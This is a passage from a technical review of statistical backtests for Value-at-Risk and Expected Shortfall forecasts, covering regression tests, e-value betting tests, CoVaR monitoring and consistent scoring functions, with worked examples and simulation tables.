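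Two earlier examples show how large the shift can be in the intercept version. If the two normal losses that share an ES of 2.338 each occur on half of all days, correct forecasts give an intercept of about 0.03 instead of 0. With the sure loss of 10 and the gamble at level 0.5, the intercept is 2.5, a quarter of the correct forecast. The test by Moldenhauer and Pitera has the same weakness, because the differences e − y then follow different distributions on the two kinds of day.

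Dimitriadis and Bayer argue that the shift is negligible for realistic daily losses, and their simulations support this. They let each day's expected return depend on the previous return with a coefficient of 0.5, far higher than is usual for stocks. Even with 5,000 days of data, the strict test rejected correct forecasts in only 4% of cases.

### Size and power of the regression tests

The shift also changes the variance of the estimates, so Dimitriadis and Bayer derived a covariance estimate that allows for a wrong VaR equation. It turned out to help even when the equation was right. The next table shows how often several tests rejected correct forecasts in 10,000 simulated records from such a model, with a nominal size of 5%:

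| Days | Strict | Strict, usual covariance | Intercept | Exceedance residuals | V1 and V2, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9% | 24% | 14% | 7% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The auxiliary and strict tests had almost the same rejection rates, so leaving out the VaR forecast made little difference here. One year of data is still too short for most of these tests.

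To compare power, Dimitriadis and Bayer first adjusted the tests' cutoffs so that all of them rejected correct forecasts equally often. A supervisor cannot do this, because it requires knowing the true distribution. With these cutoffs, the regression tests were better than the others at rejecting historical simulation. In a second experiment with 2,500 days, they distorted a GARCH model in five ways. The strict and auxiliary tests were better than exceedance residuals at detecting errors in the reaction to shocks, the average variance, the persistence of volatility and the level α. Exceedance residuals were better only when the forecaster misjudged how heavy the tail was. They largely missed the other errors, which leave the relation between VaR and ES intact.

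The simple test of V1 and V2 also had good power in the second experiment, but failed to reject historical simulation in the first. Its one-sided version rejected forecasts that were too cautious, which surprised Dimitriadis and Bayer. The sign of V1 in Nolde and Ziegel's one-sided test would explain this, because it makes having too few hits count against a bank.

### Two hundred stocks

Dimitriadis and Bayer applied the one-sided intercept test to 200 of the largest companies in the S&P 500, using 2,432 daily forecasts for each company from 2010 to August 2019. They compared GARCH models with normal and t-distributed shocks, estimated on one to eight years of data and updated at intervals from a week to a year.

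With normal shocks, the test rejected the ES forecasts for at least 94% of the stocks in every setting. With t-distributed shocks, the result depended on how much data the estimates used. For the standard GARCH model, the test rejected the forecasts for 26% to 59% of stocks with one year of data, and for 7% to 9% with four years. The results were no better for a variant in which losses raise volatility more than gains do.

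Dimitriadis and Bayer recommend heavy-tailed shocks, more than four years of data and updates at least once a quarter. They state that four years of data and quarterly updates keep all rejection rates below 11%, but their table includes one of 14% for the variant with weekly updates. Rates of 7% to 10% are weak evidence against the models, because they are only slightly above the nominal 5% and the 200 results are not independent, since stocks tend to fall together.

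### Errors in the estimated model

The standard GARCH model with t-distributed shocks had the same form whether it used one year of data or four, so many of the extra rejections with one year must come from poorly estimated parameters. The cause makes no difference to a supervisor, because a bank with a bad forecast holds the wrong amount of capital whatever the reason. But a model developer needs to know whether to change the model or just collect more data.

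A test of the model itself must allow for estimation error. Suppose a forecaster estimates a constant mean from 500 days and uses it for the next 500. The average forecast error then contains noise from both periods, so its variance is twice what the usual test assumes. A test with a nominal size of 5% would reject the correct model in about 17% of cases. Barendse and colleagues studied such effects for VaR and ES backtests in 2023. Du, Escanciano and Pei write in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) that this earlier work deals with models that have few parameters.

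Models with many predictors add another problem because forecasters often estimate them with the *lasso*, a regression method that penalises large coefficients, shrinking them towards zero and setting many to exactly zero. This makes forecasts more stable but biases the coefficients. If the lasso shrinks the coefficient of a predictor x from 1 to 0.9, an error of 0.1x remains in every ES forecast. A test that uses a test function correlated with x will detect this error and reject a model that contains all the right predictors.

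### Making the errors cancel

Du and colleagues construct a test in two steps so that small estimation errors cancel. The first step deals with VaR. They start with two residuals, written here in terms of losses: V1 for VaR and y · 1{y > v}/(1 − α) − e for ES. They then add v/(1 − α) times V1 to the ES residual. The sum is V2, and its expectation does not change when v moves slightly away from the true VaR.

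The second step deals with ES. Suppose the ES model is linear in a list of predictors, and the tester multiplies V2 by a test function h. An error in a predictor's coefficient changes the expectation of h × V2 in proportion to the average product of h and that predictor. Du and colleagues therefore regress h on all the predictors and keep only the residual, h⊥. Its average product with every predictor is zero, so small errors in the coefficients don't change the expectation of h⊥ × V2.

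The full procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate VaR from past data with a penalised quantile regression.
2. Compute v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α) for each past day and regress it on the predictors with the lasso. The fitted values are the ES forecasts.
3. Regress the test function on the same predictors, again with a penalty if there are many.
4. On each new day, compute h⊥ × V2, and use the average in a Wald test with a HAC covariance estimate.

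The last step needs a HAC estimator because the null hypothesis is weaker than conditional calibration. The null only requires the forecasts to be right given the chosen predictors, not given everything known at the time, so the daily terms can be correlated.

Because the predictors include a constant, a constant test function leaves no residual, so this protection prevents the test from checking whether ES is right on average. The test can only check for omitted predictors or nonlinear effects. The tester also needs the model and its data, so the method suits a bank's own model reviewers better than a supervisor who sees only the reported ES figures.

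Du and colleagues simulated correct models with 25 to 150 predictors and 250 to 5,000 observations, and tested on the last 30% of the observations. At a nominal size of 5%, the corrected test rejected 3.0% to 8.5% of the time, while the same test without the second step rejected 11.5% to 39.5% of the time. Even with 5,000 observations, the test without the second step rejected 33.5% of the time when there were 150 predictors, compared with 4.5% for the corrected test. Both versions use V2, so the difference comes from errors in the ES model and not from VaR.

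The corrected test is not always accurate. In another simulation, which checked whether the test could detect a missing predictor, it rejected between 7% and 15.5% of the time when that predictor had no effect. Its power also depends heavily on the test function. Using the missing predictor as the test function worked well, but using the square of the ES forecast often gave little power.

Du and colleagues then applied the test to economic growth in the G7 countries, with ES defined as the average growth one quarter ahead in the worst 10% of cases. For the United States, they tested a model that uses only recent growth. Their test functions were financial conditions, investment growth and the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). The corrected test rejected the model with a p-value of 0.0009, or 0.012 after an adjustment for 14 tests. Yet the lasso selected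 none of 60 additional financial and economic predictors for the US ES forecast. So a predictor can matter for the tail even if a method designed for stable forecasts leaves it out.

For Canada, the correction changed the results of tests for nonlinear effects in a model that included the financial predictors. It raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.81 with one set of test functions, and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.006 with the squared ES forecast. The evidence is thin in all these cases, because the test period has only about 70 quarters, and correct forecasts would put about seven of them in the worst tenth.

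## Tests that can be read after every new observation

The tests described so far evaluate a record of fixed length once, at the end. But supervisors receive a new loss every day and may want to act before the year is over. They cannot run such a test every evening and act on the first rejection, because each run adds another chance of a false alarm.

After 250 days, a one-sided binomial test of VaR at the 99% level rejects at six or more hits, which a correct forecaster has with probability 4.1%. A supervisor who computes the p-value every evening, and stops once it is 5% or less, will reject after one hit in the first 5 days, two in the first 35, three in the first 82, four in the first 137 or five in the first 198. This supervisor will reject a correct forecaster within the year with probability 15%, and that probability keeps rising in later years. Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2022),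 in *Sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales*, note that the usual corrections for multiple tests require knowing the number of tests in advance and quickly lose power as it grows.

### Betting against the forecasts

An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expectation is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be seen as the payoff of a bet that costs 1 and is fair or unfavourable under the null. For VaR, the bet pays 1/(1 − α) on a day with a hit and nothing otherwise. At level 0.975, it pays 40 with a probability of at most 2.5%, provided the forecast is not too low.

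The tester starts with a wealth of 1. Every evening she stakes a fraction λ_t of her wealth on the next day's bet and keeps the rest. If the bet pays E_t, her wealth becomes

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 − λ_t + λ_t E_t).

She may use everything she has seen so far to choose λ_t. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy can make her wealth grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/η is then at most η. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/η. Her expected final wealth is still at most 1. If she stops with probability p, her expected final wealth is also at least p/η, so p is at most η. The bound covers all days together, so she can check her wealth every evening and reject the null hypothesis when it reaches 1/η.

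### A bet on expected shortfall

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, use this e-value for ES:

E = max(y − v, 0) / ((1 − α)(e − v)).

The numerator is the day's excess over VaR, and the denominator is the average excess that the two forecasts imply. The formula follows from V2 = v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α) − e. Adding e − v to V2 leaves max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α), and dividing by e − v gives

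E = 1 + V2/(e − v).

At the true pair, V2 has expectation zero, so E has expectation 1. If the ES forecast e is too low, V2 has positive expectation for any VaR forecast below e, so the bet is favourable. Raising e lowers the payoff for every loss, so reporting a higher ES with the same VaR never hurts a bank in this test.

Suppose the forecasts are v = 1.960 and e = 2.338 every day, and the tester always stakes 1% of her wealth. The denominator is 0.025 × 0.378 = 0.00945.

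| Day | Loss | Payoff E | Wealth changes by a factor of | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 110.1 | 2.091 | 2.049 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.990 | 2.028 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 57.1 | 1.561 | 3.167 |

Without further hits, her wealth would be back at 1 after about 115 days. If she had staked everything, she would have lost it all on the first day.

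Wang and colleagues use wealth thresholds of 2, 5 and 10, which roughly correspond to minor, substantial and strong evidence. Ville's inequality only guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most 50%, 20% and 10%, respectively, but the actual rates are usually much lower in records of moderate length. A supervisor might treat a wealth of 2 as an early warning rather than conclusive evidence.

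The stakes don't affect the guarantee, but they largely determine the power. Wang and colleagues choose the stake that would have given the highest average growth of log wealth in the past. Their GREE method uses the past payoffs as they were. GREL recalculates the payoffs of past losses with today's forecasts, and GREM splits the initial wealth equally between the two methods. A simple approximation to the best stake is

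λ = Σ(E − 1) / Σ(E − 1)²,

restricted to values between 0 and ½. The five days above give 162.2/15,047, or about 1.1%.

### What the test requires of the VaR forecast

The null hypothesis is that, on every day, e_t is at least the true ES given the past and v_t equals the true VaR given the past. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this equality will rarely hold exactly. They show that the guarantee also holds if neither v_t nor the difference e_t − v_t is below its true value. This covers a bank that sets both forecasts 10% above the true values, as long as VaR is positive.

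It does not cover the cautious bank that reports its 99% VaR with the correct 97.5% ES. For standard normal losses, V2 then has an expectation of 0.12, and the e-value divides V2 by the gap between the reported ES and VaR, which is only 0.012. The expected payoff of the bet is therefore more than 11, so the test will probably reject the bank after only a few hits.

The test is also one-sided because V2 can never fall below v − e but has no upper limit. A tester who bets on high values can therefore limit how much she loses, but if she bet on low values, a single large observed loss could cost her more than her whole wealth. Wang and colleagues consider it very challenging to test for ES forecasts that are too high.

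### Bets from other identification functions

Casgrain and colleagues turn identification functions in general into bets. Each day the tester multiplies her wealth by

1 + b V(r, y),

where she chooses b the evening before so that the factor stays positive for every possible outcome. If the forecast is right, V has expectation zero and the factor has expectation 1. When V has several components, b has one coefficient for each.

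For VaR, V1 lies between −α and 1 − α, so b can take any value between −1/(1 − α) and 1/α. A negative b is a bet that the forecasts are too low, and a positive b is a bet that they are too high. The ES bet above has the same form, with V2 in place of V1 and b = λ/(e − v).

Forecasts of the mean are harder to test because r − y can be arbitrarily large in both directions. For these forecasts, Casgrain and colleagues replace the factor with exp(uV − ψ(u)), where ψ(u) is an assumed upper bound on the logarithm of the expectation of exp(uV). This assumption may require, for example, that the tail be no heavier than that of a normal distribution with a known variance, which is a severe restriction for financial losses.

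They choose b with online optimisation algorithms, which update it after every observation. Over a long record, the average daily growth of log wealth is almost as high as with the best fixed b in hindsight. If some fixed b would make log wealth grow steadily, the tester's wealth will eventually pass any threshold with probability 1, although this result does not establish how soon.

Casgrain and colleagues show that betting on identification functions does at least as well as betting on score differences when the score is convex in the forecast. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so the score difference S(r, y) − S(r′, y) is at most (r − r′) times the slope of S at r. That slope is an identification function, and a bet on it pays at least as much as a bet on the score difference for every outcome.

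### How many days it takes

Oestmann and Dickhaus study how much data the ES test needs when the VaR forecasts are correct but the gap between ES and VaR is too small by a given factor. They derive approximate lower bounds by treating the days as independent yes-or-no trials, and compare these bounds with simulations.

A calculation of this kind runs as follows. Suppose the true gap is k times the reported one and the level is 0.975. The bet pays nothing on 97.5% of days and 40k on average on the others. Now replace the payoff of every hit by this average. Because the logarithm is concave, this can only raise the expected growth of log wealth. The best stake is then (k − 1)/(40k − 1), and log wealth grows by an average of

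0.025 ln k + 0.975 ln(0.975/(1 − 0.025/k))

per day. Dividing the logarithm of the threshold by this rate gives a rough minimum for the number of days:

| True gap divided by reported gap | Wealth of 2 | Wealth of 5 | Wealth of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 377 days | 875 days | 1,252 days |
| 2 | 141 days | 328 days | 469 days |
| 3 | 63 days | 147 days | 210 days |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tester knows the best stake, and they leave out the variation in the size of the hits. If the excesses over VaR follow an exponential distribution and k is 2, reaching a wealth of 10 takes about 790 days instead of 469.

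The table also shows why heavy tails make errors harder to find. If a bank with standard normal losses reports an ES that is 10% too low, the gap between ES and VaR shrinks from 0.378 to 0.144, so k is 2.6 and the minimum for a wealth of 10 is about 260 days. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, ES lies much further beyond VaR, so the same 10% error reduces the gap only from 1.07 to 0.78. This makes k 1.4 and the minimum about 2,000 days, or eight years.

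### Betting without a VaR forecast

A tester who has only the ES forecasts cannot calculate this e-value. The tester could instead count the losses above the ES forecast, since a correct ES is exceeded with probability at most 1 − α. But a bank can understate ES badly without exceeding this limit. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, cite a proof that no e-value based only on a loss and its ES forecast can be favourable for every forecast that is too low when losses may have any distribution with a finite mean.

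Using a VaR estimated from past losses breaks the guarantee. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, any VaR error makes a correct ES forecast look too low, so the expected payoff rises above 1. If the error is small, the effect builds up slowly. For example, if losses are standard normal, the ES forecast is correct and VaR is estimated at 1.80 instead of 1.96, the expected payoff is 1.06. At a stake of 1%, expected wealth then grows by 0.06% a day. The upper bound on the probability of reaching a wealth of 10 rises from 10% to 11.7% after one year and to about 22% after five.

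Wang and Yu avoid relying on a single estimate:

1. They assume that VaR follows an AR–GARCH model, in which the mean depends on yesterday's loss and the volatility on past shocks. VaR is then the mean plus the volatility times a constant z, the VaR of the standardised shocks.
2. For every admissible combination of model parameters and z, they calculate the VaR path and the wealth that a tester would have by betting with it. The stakes are the same for all paths.
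3. They report the lowest of these wealths.

If one of the admissible paths is the true one, the lowest wealth across the paths never exceeds the wealth on the true path. The wealth on the true path satisfies Ville's inequality, so the reported wealth, which is the lowest, satisfies it too. The drawback is that the test can't reject until evidence has built up against every admissible path.

The main assumption is that a single combination of parameters and z gives the true VaR on every day of the monitoring period. The shocks need not be independent, and the shape of their distribution can change as long as its 97.5% quantile stays fixed. The ES forecasts must also exceed the true VaR by at least 0.01 times the model's volatility. In practice, Wang and Yu search a grid of parameters, which can miss the lowest wealth and so produce slightly too many rejections. Halving the grid spacing removed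 detections in at most 1% of simulated records.

The simulation used 1,000 records from an AR–GARCH model, with 500 days of monitoring and forecasts that understated the ES of the shocks by 10%. The table shows how many records reached a wealth of 5 or 10. The first three rows use the same stakes.

| Method | Normal shocks: 5 | Normal shocks: 10 | t shocks: 5 | t shocks: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
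| True parameters and true z | 68.5% | 53.8% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| True parameters, lowest wealth over z | 49.7% | 34.9% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Lowest wealth over parameters and z | 41.6% | 27.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| GREE with the true VaR | 46% | 31% | 7% | 2% |

Not knowing VaR roughly halves the chance of reaching a wealth of 10 when shocks are normal. Yet the method does almost as well as GREE, which receives the true VaR, when shocks are normal, and does better when they follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The choice of stakes can therefore matter as much as the VaR forecast. With correct ES forecasts, both methods reached a wealth of 10 in at most 2% of records, far below the limit of 10%.

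A fixed-sample ES regression, evaluated once at the end with a nominal size of 20%, rejected 54% of the records with normal shocks and 16% of those with t-distributed shocks. Fewer records, 41.6% and 12.1% respectively, reached a wealth of 5, the threshold that also limits false alarms to 20%, but the regression cannot be used to detect a problem before the end.

### Seventeen years of the NASDAQ

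Wang and Yu also monitored ES forecasts for the NASDAQ Composite index from January 2005 to December 2021. The forecasts came from AR–GARCH models estimated on the last 500 losses, except for one method that took the distribution of those losses directly. The table gives the trading day on which each test reached a wealth of 10:

| Forecast distribution | Without VaR | GREE | GREL | GREM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
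| Normal | 363 | 714 | 480 | 541 |
| t | 363 | 942 | 541 | 541 |
| Skewed t | 541 | 3,478 | 1,345 | 2,590 |
| Skewed t, ES raised by 10% | never | never | never | never |
| Last 500 losses | 764 | 925 | never | 934 |

All four tests reject the forecasts that assume normal or t-distributed shocks within four years. They reject the original skewed t forecasts between the third year and the fourteenth, but none reaches 10 once those forecasts are raised by 10%. The date of rejection can depend on a single loss. Day 541 appears four times in the table, and on that day, 27 February 2007, the index fell by almost 4%.

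Surprisingly, the method with the least information is always the fastest. For given stakes, taking the lowest wealth can only delay a rejection compared with using the true VaR. The method's speed advantage must therefore come from different stakes, errors in the reported VaR, or both. Wang and Yu add that an early rejection is evidence against the ES forecasts only if their assumptions about VaR hold. If the true VaR of the NASDAQ does not follow one fixed AR–GARCH path, the method may reject correct ES forecasts.

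### Simulated limits for a fixed period

If the monitoring period has a fixed end, testers of VaR and CoVaR can do without bets. The hits of correct VaR forecasts are independent and have a known probability, so a computer can simulate as many records of such hits as needed. Hoga and Demetrescu (2023) used this idea to monitor VaR and also developed a scheme for ES. Dimitriadis and Hoga extended the idea to CoVaR.

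Every evening, the monitoring procedure calculates a two-part statistic from the last 250 days. One part measures how far the hit rate is from its expected value, and the other measures how unevenly the hits are spaced, since clusters suggest that the forecasts react too slowly. The procedure calculates the same statistic for the joint hits of VaR and CoVaR. It uses the highest value in each simulated record over the whole monitoring period to set the limits, so that correct forecasts have at most a 10% probability of breaching any of them.

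Dimitriadis and Hoga monitor the VaR hits of the reference loss as well as the joint hits, because offsetting errors in VaR and CoVaR may not show up in the joint hits. They check for both too many and too few VaR hits, because it is unclear how an overly cautious VaR forecast affects the CoVaR forecast.

In simulations with 1,000 days and both levels at 0.95, the procedure rejected correct forecasts in 9.6% of cases for one bank and 6.4% for ten banks. The rate is lower for ten banks because the correction for testing many banks is conservative. When the forecaster had to estimate the parameters of a correct model, the rate rose to as much as 20%. Dimitriadis and Hoga count estimation errors as forecast errors, so they do not regard these rejections as false alarms.

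Dimitriadis and Hoga then monitored five large US banks, with an index of financial stocks as the reference, in four periods of 1,000 days. A model with constant correlations and normal shocks set off CoVaR alarms in the periods around the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the US tariffs of 2025, but not in the calm years from 2013 to 2016. A model with changing correlations and t-distributed shocks set off only one alarm, for VaR, after the pandemic began. They credit the changing correlations, but the t-distribution's heavier tails could also explain part of the difference.

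Tests with simulated limits have a false-alarm rate close to the permitted maximum, whereas tests based on e-values usually stay far below it but need no fixed end date. E-values also suit ES better, because the size of the excess over VaR has no known distribution even when the forecasts are correct. Wang and colleagues note that Hoga and Demetrescu's scheme requires assumptions about the loss distribution.

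The two approaches are closely related. Oestmann and Dickhaus show that any sequential test with a false-alarm rate of at most η corresponds to a wealth process that is 0 until the test rejects and 1/η afterwards. Dimitriadis and Hoga write that existing e-value methods do not extend to systemic risk measures. However, the construction by Casgrain and colleagues seems to extend to CoVaR, because both components of CoVaR's identification function, V1 and V2, are bounded. A tester could multiply her wealth each day by 1 + b₁V1 + b₂V2, with b₁ and b₂ small enough to keep the factor positive.

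## What calibration tests cannot show, and how scoring functions compare forecasts

A bank that ignores useful data can keep passing calibration tests as long as its forecasts are right given the data it does use. This is true whether the tester waits for the end of a record or bets every evening.

### The same hits, different knowledge

*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) contains an example in which each day's loss is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean μ drawn each day from the standard normal distribution. An informed forecaster learns μ the evening before and reports a VaR of μ + 1.960 at level 0.975. An uninformed forecaster knows only that losses over all days are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so he reports 2.772 every day.

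Both forecasters have independent hits on 2.5% of days, so a tester cannot distinguish them using the hits alone. To detect the uninformed forecaster, the tester needs a test function related to μ. When μ is 2, for example, losses exceed his forecast on 22% of days.

The check loss, (1{y ≤ v} − α)(v − y), does separate them. Dividing it by 1 − α gives

v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α) − y.

The first two terms have expectation g(v), whose minimum over v is ES. With a correct VaR forecast, the expected scaled check loss is therefore ES minus the mean loss, which is 2.338 for the informed forecaster and 3.306, or 41% more, for the uninformed one.

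Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove the general result in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. Suppose two forecasters are both correct given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more. The better-informed one then has the lower expected score under any strictly consistent scoring function, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. For VaR, the link with ES means that better information also lowers the average ES, here from 3.31 to 2.34.

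At level 0.975, a standard normal loss and a normal loss with mean −1.96 and standard deviation 2 both have a VaR of 1.96. Knowing which distribution the loss will follow does not improve a VaR forecast, so it does not lower the expected check loss. But the ES values are 2.34 and 2.72, so the same knowledge should improve an ES forecast. To reward it, a score has to include the ES forecast.

### A family of scores for VaR and ES

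Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, derived such scores. With the identification functions V1 and V2, their family takes the form

S(v, e, y) = V1 G(v) + 1{y > v} G(y) + (1 − α) [H(e) + H′(e) V2].

The user can choose the functions G and H. Nolde and Ziegel require G to be increasing, though it may be constant, and H to be strictly increasing and strictly concave. The score is then strictly consistent for all distributions of the loss Y that have a unique α-quantile and under which Y and G(Y) both have finite means.

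The terms with G are a version of the check loss and depend only on the VaR forecast. The conditions on H make the rest of the score work. Since V2 has expectation g(v) − e, the bracket has expectation

H(e) + H′(e)(g(v) − e).

This is the height at g(v) of the tangent to H at e. Because H is strictly concave, it lies below this tangent everywhere except at e. So for a given v, the expected score is lowest when e = g(v), where it equals H(g(v)). Because H is also increasing, H(g(v)) is lowest when g(v) is smallest. This happens at v = VaR, where g(v) = ES, so the expected score is lowest when v = VaR and e = ES.

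The derivatives of the score, wherever y differs from v, are

slope in v = [G′(v) + H′(e)] V1

slope in e = (1 − α) H″(e) V2.

Each slope is an identification function multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the loss, as Osband's principle requires. H″ is negative, so when the ES forecast is too low and V2 is positive on average, raising e lowers the expected score. The two slopes are also compatible, because differentiating the expected slope in v with respect to e gives H″(e) E[V1], and so does differentiating the expected slope in e with respect to v. CoVaR fails this compatibility requirement, so it needs a lexicographic comparison.

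Choosing G = 0 and H(e) = log e gives a score for positive ES forecasts:

S(v, e, y) = (1 − α)(log e + v/e − 1) + max(y − v, 0)/e.

Its slopes are V1/e and −(1 − α)V2/e². Dimitriadis and Bayer's regression minimises this score, apart from a constant factor. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) uses it, up to constants, to choose weights for combining up to 90 forecasting methods on six stock indices. A weighted combination of six methods, chosen for their diversity, gave the best results overall.

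Nolde and Ziegel call this the *0-homogeneous* choice. If all forecasts and losses double, every forecaster's score rises by (1 − α) log 2, so the differences between scores stay the same. A ranking therefore does not depend on whether a bank reports in dollars or in millions of dollars. A 10% error also counts as much on a calm day as on a turbulent one. Under the check loss, the same relative error counts three times as much when losses are three times as large.

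When forecasts are correct given what the forecaster knows, V2 has expectation zero and the expected score is (1 − α) times the average of log e. In the market with calm and turbulent days, a forecaster who knows the type of day reports an ES of 2.34 or 7.01, and the logarithms of these average 1.40. The forecaster who always announces a VaR of 4.93 should announce an ES of 6.19, whose logarithm is 1.82. The joint score therefore ranks the forecaster who knows the type of day higher, although both have the correct overall hit rate.

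### Making the bank beat a standard model

To compare a bank's forecasts with those of a standard model, a supervisor calculates the difference d_t between the bank's score and the standard model's score on each day. A negative value favours the bank. The test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995 divides the average difference by its estimated standard error:

T = d̄ / (σ̂/√n).

Here σ̂² is a HAC estimate of the variance, because score differences can be correlated over time. If the two models are equally good, T is approximately standard normal in long records.

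Fissler and colleagues sort the result into three zones. At the 5% level, the bank is in the green zone if T is below −1.645, which is evidence that its model is better, and in the red zone if T is above 1.645. Values in between put it in the yellow zone. The Basel zones for hit counts instead reflect increasingly strong evidence against a single model.

The supervisor still has to decide whether a yellow result counts as a pass. If it does, the supervisor has to prove that the bank's model is worse in order to fail it, whereas if it doesn't, the bank has to prove that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues favour failing yellow results because this is more conservative. They compare it to drug approval, where a manufacturer has to show in clinical trials that a new medicine works.

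The comparison used 10,000 simulated years of 250 days each, with the informed forecaster as the bank and the uninformed one as the standard model. The bank was in the green zone in 88% of years for VaR at 99% and in 87% for VaR and ES at 97.5%. It was never in the red zone. Under the Basel hit count, the bank was in the green zone in 89% of years.

If the roles are reversed and the bank is the uninformed one, its hits still have the correct distribution, so the Basel count is again green in about 89% of years. But the comparison now puts the bank in the red zone about 88% of the time, because T changes sign.

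This success rate is surprisingly high for VaR at 99%, since a correct forecaster has only 2.5 hits a year on average. The example is favourable because the informed forecaster's VaR is much lower on average, 2.33 against 3.29. This gap accounts for 87% of the expected difference in scores, so little of the difference depends on the losses.

Errors in ES alone take much longer to detect. Suppose losses are standard normal, the standard model is correct, and the bank reports the correct VaR but an ES that is 10% too low. Under the 0-homogeneous score, the difference between the two forecasts' scores, divided by 1 − α, has a mean of 0.0058 and a standard deviation of 0.152. It takes about 1,900 trading days, or seven and a half years, before the bank has an even chance of landing in the red zone.

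### Few hits favour low forecasts

On a day when neither forecaster has a hit, the difference between their scores is known the evening before. For VaR, the difference in scaled check loss then equals the difference between the two forecasts, so the lower forecast scores better. The higher forecast can score better only on a day with a hit. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, concludes that the effective sample size is the number of hits, about six in 250 days at level 0.975.

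With so few hits, the Diebold–Mariano test can be badly misleading. If a year passes without a hit, the forecaster with the lower VaR scores better every day, whether or not that forecast is the better one. The daily score differences vary little, so the estimated standard error is small and T looks highly significant. Coelho shows that the usual small-sample corrections do not solve the problem, but that a resampling version of the test, the bootstrap-t, largely does.

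The same bias appears in real data. Coelho compared six models of VaR and ES at the 97.5% level on seven stock indices, using 250-day windows. Most significant results favoured the model with the lower forecasts. Of these results, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

Comparing ES forecasts poses a further problem that longer records do not remove. Under the 0-homogeneous score, a hit adds a penalty of max(y − v, 0)/e. As the loss grows, this penalty grows faster for the forecast with the lower ES, and the gap between the two penalties has no limit. A loss too rare to appear in the record could therefore reverse any lead that the lower ES forecast has built up. Coelho proves that a tester needs an assumption about the tail to show that the lower ES forecast is better, but not to show that it is worse. A bank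 that wants a green result for a model with a lower ES therefore has to rely on an assumption about unobserved losses.

### What the scores found in Nolde and Ziegel's data

In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation with 5,000 test days, eight of the ten forecasters passed the simple calibration test for VaR and ES at 97.5%. The p-values did not rank them, but two joint scores ranked all ten. One is the 0-homogeneous score, and the other uses the square root of e for H and is homogeneous of degree ½, so an error counts twice as much when forecasts and losses are four times as large. The numbers in brackets are ranks:

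| Assumed shocks | Tail from | Calibration test (p-value) | Score of degree 0 | Score of degree ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal forecasts | known distribution | 0.131 | 0.1887 (1) | 1.1066 (1) |
| Skewed t | assumed distribution | 0.695 | 0.2195 (2) | 1.1156 (2) |
| Skewed t | extreme value theory | 0.962 | 0.2215 (3) | 1.1164 (4) |
| Skewed t | past shocks | 0.843 | 0.2221 (4) | 1.1161 (3) |
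| t | extreme value theory | 0.995 | 0.2328 (5) | 1.1208 (6) |
| t | past shocks | 0.697 | 0.2334 (6) | 1.1205 (5) |
| Normal | extreme value theory | 0.886 | 0.2381 (7) | 1.1240 (7) |
| Normal | past shocks | 0.653 | 0.2453 (8) | 1.1268 (8) |
| t | assumed distribution | 0.000 | 0.2847 (9) | 1.1472 (9) |
| Normal | assumed distribution | 0.000 | 0.3969 (10) | 1.1638 (10) |

Both scores rank the optimal forecaster first, followed by the three methods that assume the correct shocks, and then the four that assume the wrong shocks but estimate the tail from data. The calibration test had accepted all four, so the scores revealed an error that the test did not detect.

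In another simulation, Nolde and Ziegel show that ranking forecasters by how close their calibration statistics are to the ideal can place a worse forecaster above a better one. One forecaster, the "magician", knows the true model, and three "historians" use only the last 250, 500 or 1,000 losses. Over 5,000 days, the magician's 99% VaR had a hit rate of 1.08%, while the 1,000-day historian's was 0.96%, which is closer to 1%. But the magician had the lowest average check loss, 0.0275, compared with 0.0302 to 0.0309 for the historians. For ES, even over 95,000 days, one historian's average exceedance residual was 0.0084, closer to zero than the magician's −0.0102. The magician again had a clearly better joint score.

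The choice of score can change a ranking, although the best possible forecast is the same under every strictly consistent score. In the table, changing the score only swaps models in adjacent places, but at level 0.754 the t model with its own tail is seventh of ten under the score of degree ½ and last under the score of degree 0. The effect is larger for expectiles, where at the highest level the same model is third under one score and ninth under the other. Nolde and Ziegel attribute such disagreements to wrong models and estimation error, and found that rankings needed at least 1,000 test days to become reasonably stable.

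For the NASDAQ, different models rank first under the two joint scores, though by tiny margins. The skewed t model with extreme value theory ranks first under the score of degree 0, by 0.9597 to 0.9607, and the normal model with extreme value theory ranks first under the score of degree ½, by 1.6560 to 1.6563. Oddly, the normal model does this well under both scores after failing the general calibration test. Nolde and Ziegel suspect that the calibration test result depends mainly on the distribution assumed when fitting the volatility model, while the scores depend mainly on the method used for the tail.

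They recommend that supervisors use the score of degree 0. It does not depend on units, it requires weaker assumptions about how heavy the tails are, and its rankings agreed somewhat better with the calibration tests. Whichever score is used, a supervisor would have to fix it in advance, because a bank that could choose afterwards would pick the score that favoured its own forecasts.

### Whether ES needs a score to be tested

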